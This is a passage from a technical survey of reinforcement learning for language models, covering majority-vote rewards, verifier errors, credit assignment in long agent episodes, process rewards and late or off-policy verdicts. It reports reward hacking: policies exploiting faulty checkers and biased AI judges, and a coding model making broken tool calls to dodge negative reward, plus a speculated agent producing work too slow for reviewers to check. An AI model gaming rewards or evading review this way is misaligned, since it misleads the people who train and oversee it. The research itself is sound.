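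The gains must therefore come from questions with correct labels or from effects that carry over between questions. He et al. found evidence of such carry-over. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, and its accuracy on two competition benchmarks still rose. Becoming more decisive apparently helped on problems where its majority answer was right. Gupta and Joshi also warn that Qwen2.5-Math's training data may have included AIME 2024, which could inflate the gains on that benchmark.

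He and colleagues found that, with about 17,000 problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer initially worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed this collapse until about 1,000 updates but did not prevent it. In 600-update runs, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that the policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

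Rewards for confidence failed sooner than voting in most cases. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

An average score can hide the early damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were newly learned, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

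### How much outside checking restores

Wang and colleagues point out that a decisive wrong majority among the policy's own answers looks just as reliable as a decisive right one, so detecting it requires outside information.

Checking the majority answer with a formal verifier can be enough to nearly match training on correct answers. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote only proposes an answer, and the policy earns the normal reward if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies it. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers.

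Adding some correct labels also helps, but it matters which problems are labelled. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) selects problems for labelling and uses majority votes for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose them, but not when they were chosen at random.

Egashira and colleagues also tried limiting the perfect checker to some updates and using the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect checker for one update in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse with keyword B required it every second update. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded pattern but combined it with correct working. The faulty checker then passed everything and contributed no gradient, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker.

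A model can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this with puzzles in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The share of correct rewards fell at around update 200 as the policy began to exploit its own checking, but it then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, but its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

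### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows, levels off or collapses, while the error rate mainly determines how much accuracy is lost within each case. In one study they survey, which used an AI judge for mathematics, 5 of 10 runs collapsed after the policy found an exploitable error that nobody had planted. In another study, researchers deliberately gave a judge eight biases, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 updates but never exploited the other two.

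The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. The narrow range of models matters because model families differ in how readily they exploit errors. In one experiment, two Qwen models learned to exploit a faulty test, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted even after training on examples that included the exploit.

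Only seven studies tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks. They also found no theory that predicts how exploitable errors develop under GRPO, although Rad and colleagues have one for random errors.

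## Verdicts that arrive at the end of a long episode

A coding agent works for sixty turns, breaks a function on turn 3, and fails its tests at the end. The score of the episode (the gradient of its log-probability) is the sum of the scores of its actions, so the gradient estimate is

estimate = (R − b) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

Here R is the reward, b is the baseline and sₜ is the score of action t. The same number multiplies every term, so the failed test makes the 59 harmless turns less likely along with the broken edit. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the verdict. A baseline can vary by position, as the Optimal Token Baseline of Li and colleagues does, but there is still only one verdict per episode.

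*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem. Answers to school word problems are 200 to 800 tokens long, while software-repair episodes take 20 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

### One choice that matters

Suppose an episode has T independent yes-or-no choices, each with its own logit and a 0.5 probability of yes. Only one of them affects the verdict. The reward is 1 if the agent gets that choice right and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is the mean reward, 0.5. Every advantage and every choice's score is then either +0.5 or −0.5.

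For the choice that matters, the advantage and the score always have the same sign, so each rollout gives exactly the true gradient, 0.25. For each of the other T − 1 choices, the signs agree half the time, so the estimate is equally likely to be +0.25 or −0.25, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.0625.

| Number of choices, T | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
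| Total variance of one estimate | 0 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 62 |
| Rollouts for a 10% relative error | 1 | 900 | 9,900 | 99,900 |

In this example, the noise doesn't slow learning. The logit that matters rises as fast with 1,000 choices as with one, while the others wander without affecting the reward. In a real model, choices share parameters, so wandering in one disturbs the others. Developers also commonly cap the length of the whole update. With T = 100, the update from one rollout is ten times as long as its useful part, so a cap just large enough for the useful part alone would shrink that part to a tenth of its length. The wandering can also change behaviour that nobody rates.

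### Why length alone does not determine the noise

In their argument for evolution strategies, Zheng and colleagues found the same linear growth by assuming that the verdict depends only weakly on any single action, that the scores of different turns are uncorrelated, and that each turn contributes about equally. The second assumption always holds, because an action's score averages zero given everything before it. The other two can easily fail.

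Turns rarely add equal amounts of noise. A yes-or-no choice made with probability p has a score variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. This means about 25 choices at p = 0.99 add as much noise as one at p = 0.5. A long answer of mostly routine text can therefore be less noisy than a short one with many uncertain choices.

The verdict can also depend strongly on every action. Suppose the agent succeeds only if it gets all T choices right, each with probability 0.9, and the developer uses no baseline. Going from 10 choices to 100 cuts the variance of the gradient estimate more than 800-fold, because most rollouts now fail and contribute nothing. But the gradient shrinks by a larger factor than the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.005.

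*S2T-RLHF* (2026) also has to assume that the contributions of different steps are not negatively correlated to conclude that the squared length of the gradient estimate grows with the length of the text. Zhang warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, since the variance also depends on how the step scores covary, on the baseline and on which episodes the policy produces. Elsewhere in the same survey, Zhang says the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse for 100 turns than for one. The warning is sounder, because in the example with one choice that matters, the ratio for that choice doesn't depend on T.

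*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2025) uses a more useful quantity than length, which is how much each step contributes to the variance of the final reward. In a deterministic environment, these contributions add up to the total variance, and each one is the amount by which the expected reward differs among the actions the policy might take at that step. A 0/1 reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so the average step in a 1,000-step episode contributes at most 0.00025, which means that either every step matters very little or a few "critical forks" matter a lot.

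The number of rollouts needed to estimate the value of a choice at such a fork depends on the steps that follow it. Suppose the agent makes the right choice half the time and then has to complete 20 more steps, each with a 0.9 probability of success. By Li's formula, the developer needs about 29 rollouts that include the right choice before the signal equals the noise. With 50 steps left, the developer needs about 770. Restarting the agent many times from the fork doesn't avoid this, because each continuation still has to succeed before it provides any information.

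### Counting only later rewards

If rewards arrive during the episode, the developer can multiply each action's score by the reward-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards that come after the action. Dropping the earlier rewards adds no bias, because an action cannot influence rewards the agent has already received, so they act as a baseline and average out. If every turn brings an independent, equally noisy reward, dropping the earlier ones roughly halves the variance.

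With a single verdict at the end, however, every action precedes the reward, and reward-to-go changes nothing.

Reward-to-go also assumes that an action cannot affect rewards assigned to earlier turns. This can fail when an overseer rates each turn after reading the finished transcript. Suppose the agent downloads a harmless-looking file on turn 10 and uses it in a break-in on turn 50. The overseer might then give turn 10 a low rating. Reward-to-go would leave that penalty out of the update for turn 50, even though the action on turn 50 helped cause it, and the gradient estimate would be biased.

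### Discounting

Discounting multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step between the action and the reward. At γ = 0.99, an action taken 100 steps before the verdict gets 37% of the verdict's value as credit, and one taken 500 steps before gets less than 1%. This reduces noise from distant actions, but it also shrinks their true gradient, which biases learning against early decisions.

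Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on when the important choice occurs. In the T = 100 example, the useful gradient is about 0.10 times the standard deviation of the total noise. Discounting at 0.99 raises this ratio to 0.15 if the important choice comes last and lowers it to 0.06 if it comes first. A developer who worries about an agent's opening plan should therefore be wary of discounting.

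Discounting also favours short episodes, because early actions receive more credit when success comes after fewer steps. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), which discounts more where the model is uncertain, suggests that its implicit penalty on long, uncertain beginnings may partly explain why its responses became shorter. That observation comes from a single random seed, but the mechanism could discourage an agent from taking extra turns to check its work.

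### Learned value functions and bootstrapping

PPO usually turns a critic's predictions of the final reward into advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the change in the prediction at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction before action t and rₜ is the reward that follows it. The advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. With γ = λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel. The advantage is then the actual later reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline. With λ = 0, only the immediate change in the prediction remains. Using a later prediction in place of the observed outcome is called bootstrapping.

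Suppose only choice 50 of 100 affects the verdict, and the critic is perfect. The critic predicts 0.5 until that choice, and 0 or 1 afterwards. With λ = 1, the 50 later choices get an advantage of zero, but the 49 earlier ones still get +0.5 or −0.5 at random. With λ = 0, that noise disappears because only choice 50 gets a nonzero advantage.

Now suppose the critic's value estimate doesn't drop until ten turns after the mistake at choice 50. With λ = 0, choice 50 gets no gradient. With λ = 0.95, it gets 60% of its gradient, because 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, but the choices around it get noise again. The critic's errors bias the gradient estimate, and λ controls how much.

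Delay also makes the critic harder to train. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct a bootstrapped critic's bias can grow exponentially with the delay. Li adds that if 50 steps must each succeed with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 0.5%, and a critic with a typical error of 1 percentage point cannot distinguish a good position from a hopeless one. Li predicts that the logarithm of this chance would be easier to learn, because it turns the product of 50 probabilities into a sum, and leaves this for experiments to test.

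GRPO uses the same group mean as its baseline at every turn, even after a successful search has made a right answer much more likely. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between this baseline and the actual chance of success in a search task by grouping moments at which different rollouts had received identical results. The gap grew with the permitted number of turns. In their main experiments, GRPO's reward collapsed abruptly, while PPO trained more steadily but took longer because its critic had to learn first.

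The developer can also replace the critic with fresh rollouts. Zhang describes VinePPO as restarting the policy several times from points within an answer and averaging the outcomes. This avoids a critic's errors but requires many more verdicts. Eight restarts at each of 100 turns would add 800 verdicts per episode. To restart an agent, the developer must also restore its environment, including files, web pages and hidden server state. AgentPRM therefore uses bootstrapping to train a critic that scores each turn, and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling turns with restarted rollouts.

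### Redistributing the verdict

*RUDDER* was an early attempt to move a delayed reward back to the actions that caused it. The developer trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final reward, then rewards each step by the change in that prediction. If a coding agent finds the faulty line and the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8, that turn receives a reward of 0.5.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards within an episode leaves the best policies unchanged, because the episode's total reward stays the same. This holds even for a poor redistribution. But if the developer still credits each action with the sum of all later rewards, much of the original noise can remain. Noise falls much more when each action is credited with only its immediate redistributed reward. That method is unbiased only if the redistribution is ideal, meaning that no action changes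 the expected value of later redistributed rewards.

A predictor that reads the whole episode may also attribute the reward to the agent's closing statement that all tests passed and ignore the edit that made them pass, because the statement predicts the verdict almost perfectly. *RUDDER* calls this the explaining-away problem. Requiring a prediction at every step helps, because the predictor then has to raise its estimate when the edit happens.

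On artificial tasks, *RUDDER* learned much faster than methods that used the delayed reward directly. It improved PPO's Atari scores most in games with delayed rewards.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action was in episodes that succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

where all the probabilities are for the same situation. An irrelevant action has a ratio of 1. In the example with one choice that matters, the right choice has a ratio of 2. With the exact ratio, the developer could recover each action's value without bias, but estimating it for free-form text is difficult.

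Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the policy as its own critic. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. It divides that probability by its average over the episode instead of by the action's original probability.

This shortcut can reverse the credit between two actions. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.95 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while an important one rises from 0.2 to 0.4 once the outcome is known. The true ratios are 1 for the routine action and 2 for the important one. The shortcut instead divides each hindsight probability by their average, 0.675, which gives 1.41 for the routine action and 0.59 for the important one. HCAPO then compares the results across rollouts, which may offset part of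 the error. It also keeps GRPO's ordinary advantage and sets negative hindsight credit to zero in successful episodes.

Jiang and colleagues instead pool actions with similar meanings, so that two phrasings of the same search query share evidence. An embedding model represents each action as a vector, and an action earns more credit the closer its vector is to those of actions in successful episodes. This reduces variance but introduces some bias, because actions that resemble past successes gain credit whether or not they contributed to success, and an unusual but effective approach can lose credit.

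| Average score (%) | PPO | GRPO | Hindsight, current successes | Hindsight, stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, 3 billion parameters | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search questions, 7 billion parameters | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, 3 billion parameters | 76.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| TextCraft, 7 billion parameters | 89.0 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

The version with stored successes can learn even when every current rollout fails, which resembles training on demonstrations. It did almost as well when Jiang and colleagues removed the outcome reward from training, so much of its benefit may come from imitating earlier successes rather than from identifying which actions caused them.

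Zhang proves that when something missing from the transcript influences both the action and the outcome, two situations can produce identical transcripts even though the action helps in one and harms in the other. This limits a critic that tries to explain what caused the outcome of one finished transcript. It doesn't undermine the plain policy gradient, because the policy chooses its actions at random given the text it sees, so their outcomes can be compared fairly.

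### Process rewards

A process reward rates each step directly. In the example with T = 100, all the noise would disappear if a judge rated only the choice that matters and the developer applied that rating only to that choice. A monitor that flags a forbidden edit can reduce the noise in a similar way by recording the turn in which the edit occurred. But if the developer penalizes only that turn, the policy gets no gradient against earlier steps that made the edit likely.

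Process rewards introduce bias when steps look good but don't lead to a good result. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a process reward model gave solutions with wrong final answers an average score of about 0.56. Its method subtracts the average score for wrong answers, so that they earn no bonus overall but their scores still differ. This also cut the variance of their scores by 76%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight rollouts per prompt matched or beat one trained with 16 rollouts and outcome rewards alone.

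Adding up step ratings can also reward padding. Ten steps rated 0.9 earn 9 points, and twenty earn 18. Zhang describes a method, PURE, that values a position by its worst future step, so extra safe steps earn nothing and cannot hide an error. *RUDDER* avoids the padding problem differently. It rewards changes in a prediction, and these rewards add up to the final prediction however many steps there are.

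Step ratings are easiest to obtain in mathematics, where a judge can often check each line. To rate a web search, a judge may need to see what it returned.

### Outcome and process rewards in theory

Knowing only the total reward sounds like a severe handicap, but under some conditions it costs little. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that gets within ε of the best policy with a number of episodes of order

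C H³ / ε²

times a measure of how complex the reward and value functions are. H is the number of steps. C, the coverability, is small if one fixed mixture of experience includes every situation and action at least 1/C as often as any policy under consideration would meet it. The bound is only a factor of about H worse than the one for an existing algorithm that sees a reward at every step. Preferences between pairs of episodes are enough for a similar bound. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier result that outcome and process rewards are statistically equivalent when learning from a fixed dataset with good coverage.

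The algorithm searches jointly for reward and value functions that fit the data, rather than using a policy gradient. This search is generally too hard to compute for a large model. Learning a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely.

Coverage is also a strong assumption for text. If the policies under consideration include one for every possible text of H tokens from a vocabulary of k, then C is kᴴ and the bound is useless. The bound helps only when the policies stay close enough to a shared starting point.

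Chen and colleagues show that without such coverage, the gap can be exponential even when an episode has only two steps. They construct problems whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner who sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one who sees only the sum, as with an outcome reward, needs a number that grows exponentially with d. The sum is as hard to learn as a function that is flat for most actions and rises only near the right one, so most attempts reveal nothing about where that action is.

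For language models, the closest result is from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu. Process rewards remove their barrier for answers outside the base model's support, because the number of verdicts no longer depends on the probability of the whole correct response. It depends instead on the lowest probability the base model gives any single correct token after a correct beginning. For a response of L tokens, the required number of verdicts is about

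(L/β + 1/ε)/γ²

up to logarithmic factors, where β is that lowest probability on all but a small share of prompts, ε is the target error and γ here is the margin between correct and incorrect tokens.

If the base model gives each of 100 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole response correctly about once in 38,000 attempts, whereas L/β is 111. At a probability of 0.5 per token, the figures are about 10³⁰ and 200. The algorithm tries tokens at each position until the verifier approves one, then moves to the next, so it never has to get the whole response right by chance.

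The theorem assumes that the verifier recognizes every correct beginning without error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows how small errors accumulate. In its example, a model should write texts from two equally good tokens, but the verifier overrates one of them by a factor of 1 + ε. If the model chooses each token by the verifier's ratings, the distortion in the distribution of texts grows as ε√H until it reaches its maximum.

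With ε = 0.1, the model picks the favoured token 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 tokens the difference is hard to notice, but over 10,000 the distorted and correct distributions barely overlap. This example involves sampling from a fixed model, but a policy trained to match the same token-by-token preferences would acquire the same distortion.

### When denser credit over-rewards luck

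Experiments with agents generally favour step-level credit. GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, finds states that several rollouts of the same task reached and compares what happened after each action taken there. It adds this comparison to the ordinary advantage and needs no extra verdicts. In *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GiGPO and their own correction, ECPO, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 models, with the HCAPO figures taken from Tan, Yang and colleagues.

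| Tasks completed (%) | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 87.5 | 64.6 | 90.8 | 72.4 |
| HCAPO | not tested | not tested | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| ECPO | 92.7 | 71.9 | 91.9 | 74.7 |

The HCAPO and ECPO papers report identical GRPO results for the 7-billion-parameter model, so they probably share one set of baseline runs and do not independently confirm those results.

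GiGPO's weakness is that it often compares very few rollouts. In one case, eight rollouts reached the same state. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, GiGPO gives each success an advantage of 0.38 and the failure −2.65. Action A's average advantage is therefore −0.05, while action B's is 0.38 based on a single attempt.

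This is mostly noise, although Li, Zhou and colleagues call it a bias. If action B succeeds half the time, it will fail in as many such groups as it succeeds in, and when its single rollout fails alongside the same seven others, it gets −1.73. On average, B is discouraged, as it should be, but individual updates vary widely. States with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% of the states compared as the policy concentrated on its most likely actions, and the reward fluctuated late in training.

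ECPO first pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action toward the average for that state. It then reduces the weight of states where outcomes vary more within each action than between actions. With the paper's settings, the first correction hardly changes the advantage of action B, because ECPO then divides by the standard deviation between actions, which the correction also shrinks. The second reduces the weight of this comparison to 2%. Yet each correction alone raised the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld by about 2 points. The first may instead help by giving the same credit to every rollout that took the same action, which averages out luck in later steps.

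Even with this flaw, GiGPO beat GRPO by 14.7 points on ALFWorld with the smaller model. The flaw made GiGPO less stable than training with better-calibrated credit and lowered its score by about 5 points. However, ECPO's success rate on tasks involving two objects was 10 points below GiGPO's.

More verdicts helped more than better calibration. Going from four to eight rollouts per task raised GiGPO from 71.9% to 87.5%, while ECPO reached 76.6% with four rollouts. But when each verdict takes an hour of a person's time, ECPO may still be the better choice, since it gains 4.7 points without requiring more verdicts.

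## Verdicts that arrive after the policy has changed

Suppose auditors take three weeks to read a sample of an agent's episodes. By the time they report, training has changed the agent, so their verdicts apply to an earlier policy. User complaints and expert reviews can be late in the same way. The previous section covered delays between an action and the end of its episode. In this section, the delay comes after the episode ends, and the policy changes before anyone judges the episode.

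### Why old rollouts give the wrong gradient

The score-function estimator averages over rollouts sampled from the current policy π. If an earlier policy μ produced the rollouts, the plain average estimates Σ μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y; θ), which has μ(y) where the policy gradient has π(y; θ).

Suppose the agent edited a protected file in 10% of episodes when the auditors sampled them, but now does so in 1%. With a reward of −1 for an edit and 0 otherwise, the true gradient for the editing logit is −0.0099. The audited episodes give −0.099 on average, which is ten times too large. If the developer instead sets the reward to 0 for an edit and 1 otherwise, the same episodes give −0.009 on average.

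The coding matters because the current policy's score averages zero only over that policy's own rollouts. Over the audited episodes it averages +0.09, so a judge who gave every episode a reward of 1 would push the rate of edits back up toward its old level. If the audit's mean reward is subtracted, both codings give −0.09, but this is the gradient at the old policy.

The importance weights that an earlier section used for rare events correct this. With w(y) = π(y; θ)/μ(y), the average over rollouts from μ is again the true gradient:

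∇F(θ) = E[ w(y) r(y) ∇log π(y; θ) ]

In the example, an episode with an edit gets a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1, and any other episode gets 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. With these weights, the estimate averages −0.0099 under both codings.

Computing the weights requires the old policy's probability for every token, so the developer must store those probabilities or keep the old parameters. The probabilities of a website's responses cancel, as they do in the policy gradient, provided the website hasn't changed. Reweighting can't add behaviour that the old policy never produced.

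### What the weights cost

A text's weight, w, is the product of its tokens' weights. It averages 1 over the old policy's rollouts, so its variance is its second moment (the average of w²) minus 1. Suppose each token's weight has a second moment of 1.001, which corresponds to a typical change of about 3% in the token's probability. If the tokens are independent, the second moment for T tokens is 1.001^T.

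| Tokens | Second moment of the weight | Effective sample size of 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 905 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | less than 1 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate. For large batches, it is the number of rollouts divided by the second moment of the weights, and developers estimate it from a batch as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a rollout's weight. The approximation assumes that a rollout's weight is mostly unrelated to its contribution to the gradient.

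At 10,000 tokens, the batch formula can badly overstate how much a batch is worth, because it never gives a value below 1. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal, the median rollout has a weight of about 0.007, and half of the average weight comes from the one rollout in about 1,300 whose weight exceeds 148. Most batches of 1,000 contain few such rollouts or none.

### Reusing old simulation runs

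A bank that estimates its risk every week can reweight last week's simulated markets instead of simulating everything again. Operations researchers call this green simulation. *Green Simulation Optimization Using Likelihood Ratio Estimators* (Eckman and Feng, 2018) shows that reweighting can give wrong estimates when the old results influenced the choice of the current settings.

Their smallest example amounts to tossing coins. The first coin lands heads half the time. After one toss, the search picks a second coin that lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and a head usually leads to the 2/3 coin. The search then estimates the second coin's chance of heads from one toss of each coin, with the first toss reweighted. The estimate averages 0.25 when the true chance is 1/3 and 0.86 when it is 2/3, because the search uses the first toss both to choose the second coin and to estimate its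 chance of heads.

Training twice on the same rollout risks the same double counting. Late verdicts avoid it if the audited episodes came from ordinary use and played no part in training. If the episodes were part of training, using more rollouts per update reduces the bias. *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling* (Lin, Wang and Zhou, 2024) proves that, for one method that reuses rollouts, the bias eventually becomes negligible and reuse speeds up convergence.

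Reusing old verdicts is worthwhile when the effective sample size stays large and a new verdict takes far more work than recomputing some probabilities. According to the table, 1,000 old reviews of 1,000-token answers are worth about 370 new ones, which would take an expert about 370 hours at an hour each. For 10,000-token episodes, 1,000 old reviews are worth less than one new review.

### Accepting bias to reduce variance

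Truncation replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. With a cap of 8 and the 10,000-token rollouts above, the second moment falls from 22,000 to 1.3, but the average weight also falls from 1 to 0.28. The missing 72% comes entirely from rollouts that the current policy is more than eight times as likely to produce as the old one was. This should concern an overseer, because truncation undercounts the behaviour that spread after the audit.

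The full weight for a token is the product of the ratios for the text before it, the token itself, and the text after it. PPO and GRPO keep only the token's own ratio and clip its effect, so the weight doesn't grow with length, but the estimate is biased.

Removing that bias is not always worthwhile. In the simplified model of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, limiting the weights to between 1/ζ and ζ worsens the guaranteed rate of learning by a factor of ζ², so the best guarantee comes from using no weights. Only the one correct answer earns a reward in that model, so an old success is worth imitating whichever policy produced it. This reason does not extend to penalties for violations, which give the policy nothing to imitate.

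### How much lag training has tolerated

Most experiments on stale data come from asynchronous training, in which some machines generate rollouts while others update the policy, so that training doesn't have to wait for the slowest episode. The rollouts are a few updates old by the time training uses them. The verdicts usually come from automatic checkers.

A lag of a few updates does little harm. *DORA* (2026) allowed rollouts to be up to three versions old. Rollouts one version old passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap nearly disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems produce longer answers, which take more time to finish and so are more likely to be stale. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly at 8 updates, the largest lag tested. *Limite 1B*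 (2026) cut the average number of updates per rollout policy from 19 to 9 to make training more stable, but the run averaging 9 eventually became unstable too.

Much larger lags are possible with the right correction. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, stored rollouts for 256 updates before using them. Standard clipping lowered accuracy because it discarded many tokens at points where the policy was uncertain and had most to learn. Without clipping, the policy at first learned nearly as well as with fresh data, then collapsed. Their method discards the tokens whose probability has changed most, until the average squared log-ratio in the batch is at most 0.04. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it discarded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for standard clipping.

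Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went to 1,024 updates and traced a similar collapse to badly rated responses containing a token that had become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as before. Ignoring those tokens didn't help, but ignoring the ones after them did. The later tokens had ordinary ratios, but the current policy would almost never write the text before them, and GRPO leaves out the ratio for that preceding text. Their method widens the clipping range and drops such responses entirely.

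In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the full product of ratios with a cap of 8. Training collapsed at a lag of 10 updates, shortly after the effective sample size fell. They therefore scaled down the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size, and adapted the least-variance baseline by weighting each reward by w² times the squared score. With both changes, training on mathematics remained stable at a lag of 128.

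| Correction | Task | Lag in updates | Nearly fresh data | Stale data, simpler method | Stale data, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding outlying tokens | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 256 | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Wide clipping, dropped responses | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,024 | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Wide clipping, dropped responses | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
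| Smaller steps, weighted baseline | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 72.0% | collapsed | 71.6% |
| Smaller steps, weighted baseline | Mathematics with tools | 2 | 26.7% | collapsed | 27.8% |

The first three rows report each run's best checkpoint, so a collapse late in training would not lower the values shown. In the last row, responses ran to 12,000 tokens with up to five tool calls, and capped weights failed at a lag of only two updates, as expected if the variance grows with length.

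The ratio for the text after a token matters as well. An old rollout records how the old policy finished the task, so an early action may look bad only because the old policy handled the later steps badly. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) weights the tokens and also corrects the advantages for this, and it kept its gains at a lag of 64. On agent tasks, *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a limited stretch of tokens, and training remained stable 50 updates off-policy.

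Lags measured in policy updates are not comparable across experiments. *Stale but Stable* (2026) calls the number of updates a coarse label, because the loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved. A thousand updates at a low learning rate may change the policy less than ten at a high one.

### From hours to weeks

In the runs by Tian and colleagues, 1,024 updates took between 3 and 13 hours, depending on the model. At that pace, the verdict from a three-week audit would arrive 40,000 to 170,000 updates late. Their longest lag came from using one set of rollouts for all 4,096 updates, which lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 45.7%. None of these experiments tests a delay of weeks, and their success at shorter lags is weak evidence that a delay that long would be manageable.

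*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) is the closest proposal for handling late verdicts. The policy trains immediately on a fast, rough rating. When the slow verdict arrives, the method multiplies the difference between the two ratings by a capped weight and adds the result to the next update's advantage. In a toy problem with three states and two actions, this reduced the error in the policy about 48-fold.

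That comparison assumed the policy had not changed while the verdict was pending, which removes the main difficulty. The proof has a similar gap. It requires the capped weights to average 1, but the default cap is also 1, so the condition holds only if every weight equals 1. Raj leaves full language-model training for later work.

A developer can also slow training to match the pace of the verdicts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions, which arrive within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can produce a new version every five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks.

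If training waits for only some of the verdicts and discards the rollouts nobody has judged yet, it favours behaviour that is quick to judge. Jackson and colleagues describe a related failure. They originally discarded episodes with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An agent could similarly learn to produce work that takes reviewers too long to read.

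### Predicting the late verdict

The developer can fit a reward model to the late verdicts and use it to rate new rollouts instead of reweighting old ones. The current policy then generates all the rollouts used in the update, so the gradient needs no importance weights. However, the update includes the gradient of the reward model's average error, as it would with any judge that makes systematic errors.

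Those errors tend to grow as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a reward model fitted to an old policy's outputs is the best approximation of human preferences only for those outputs. If the model cannot represent those preferences exactly, even unlimited labels on the old outputs may lead to the wrong policy.

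They refit the reward model from time to time, weighting the old comparisons by how likely the current policy is to write both answers. This needs no new labels, and it beat standard PPO on summarization and chatbot tasks. But the weighting brings back the variance. Each comparison involves two answers, so with 1,000 tokens in each, the second moment in the earlier example rises from 2.7 to 7.4.

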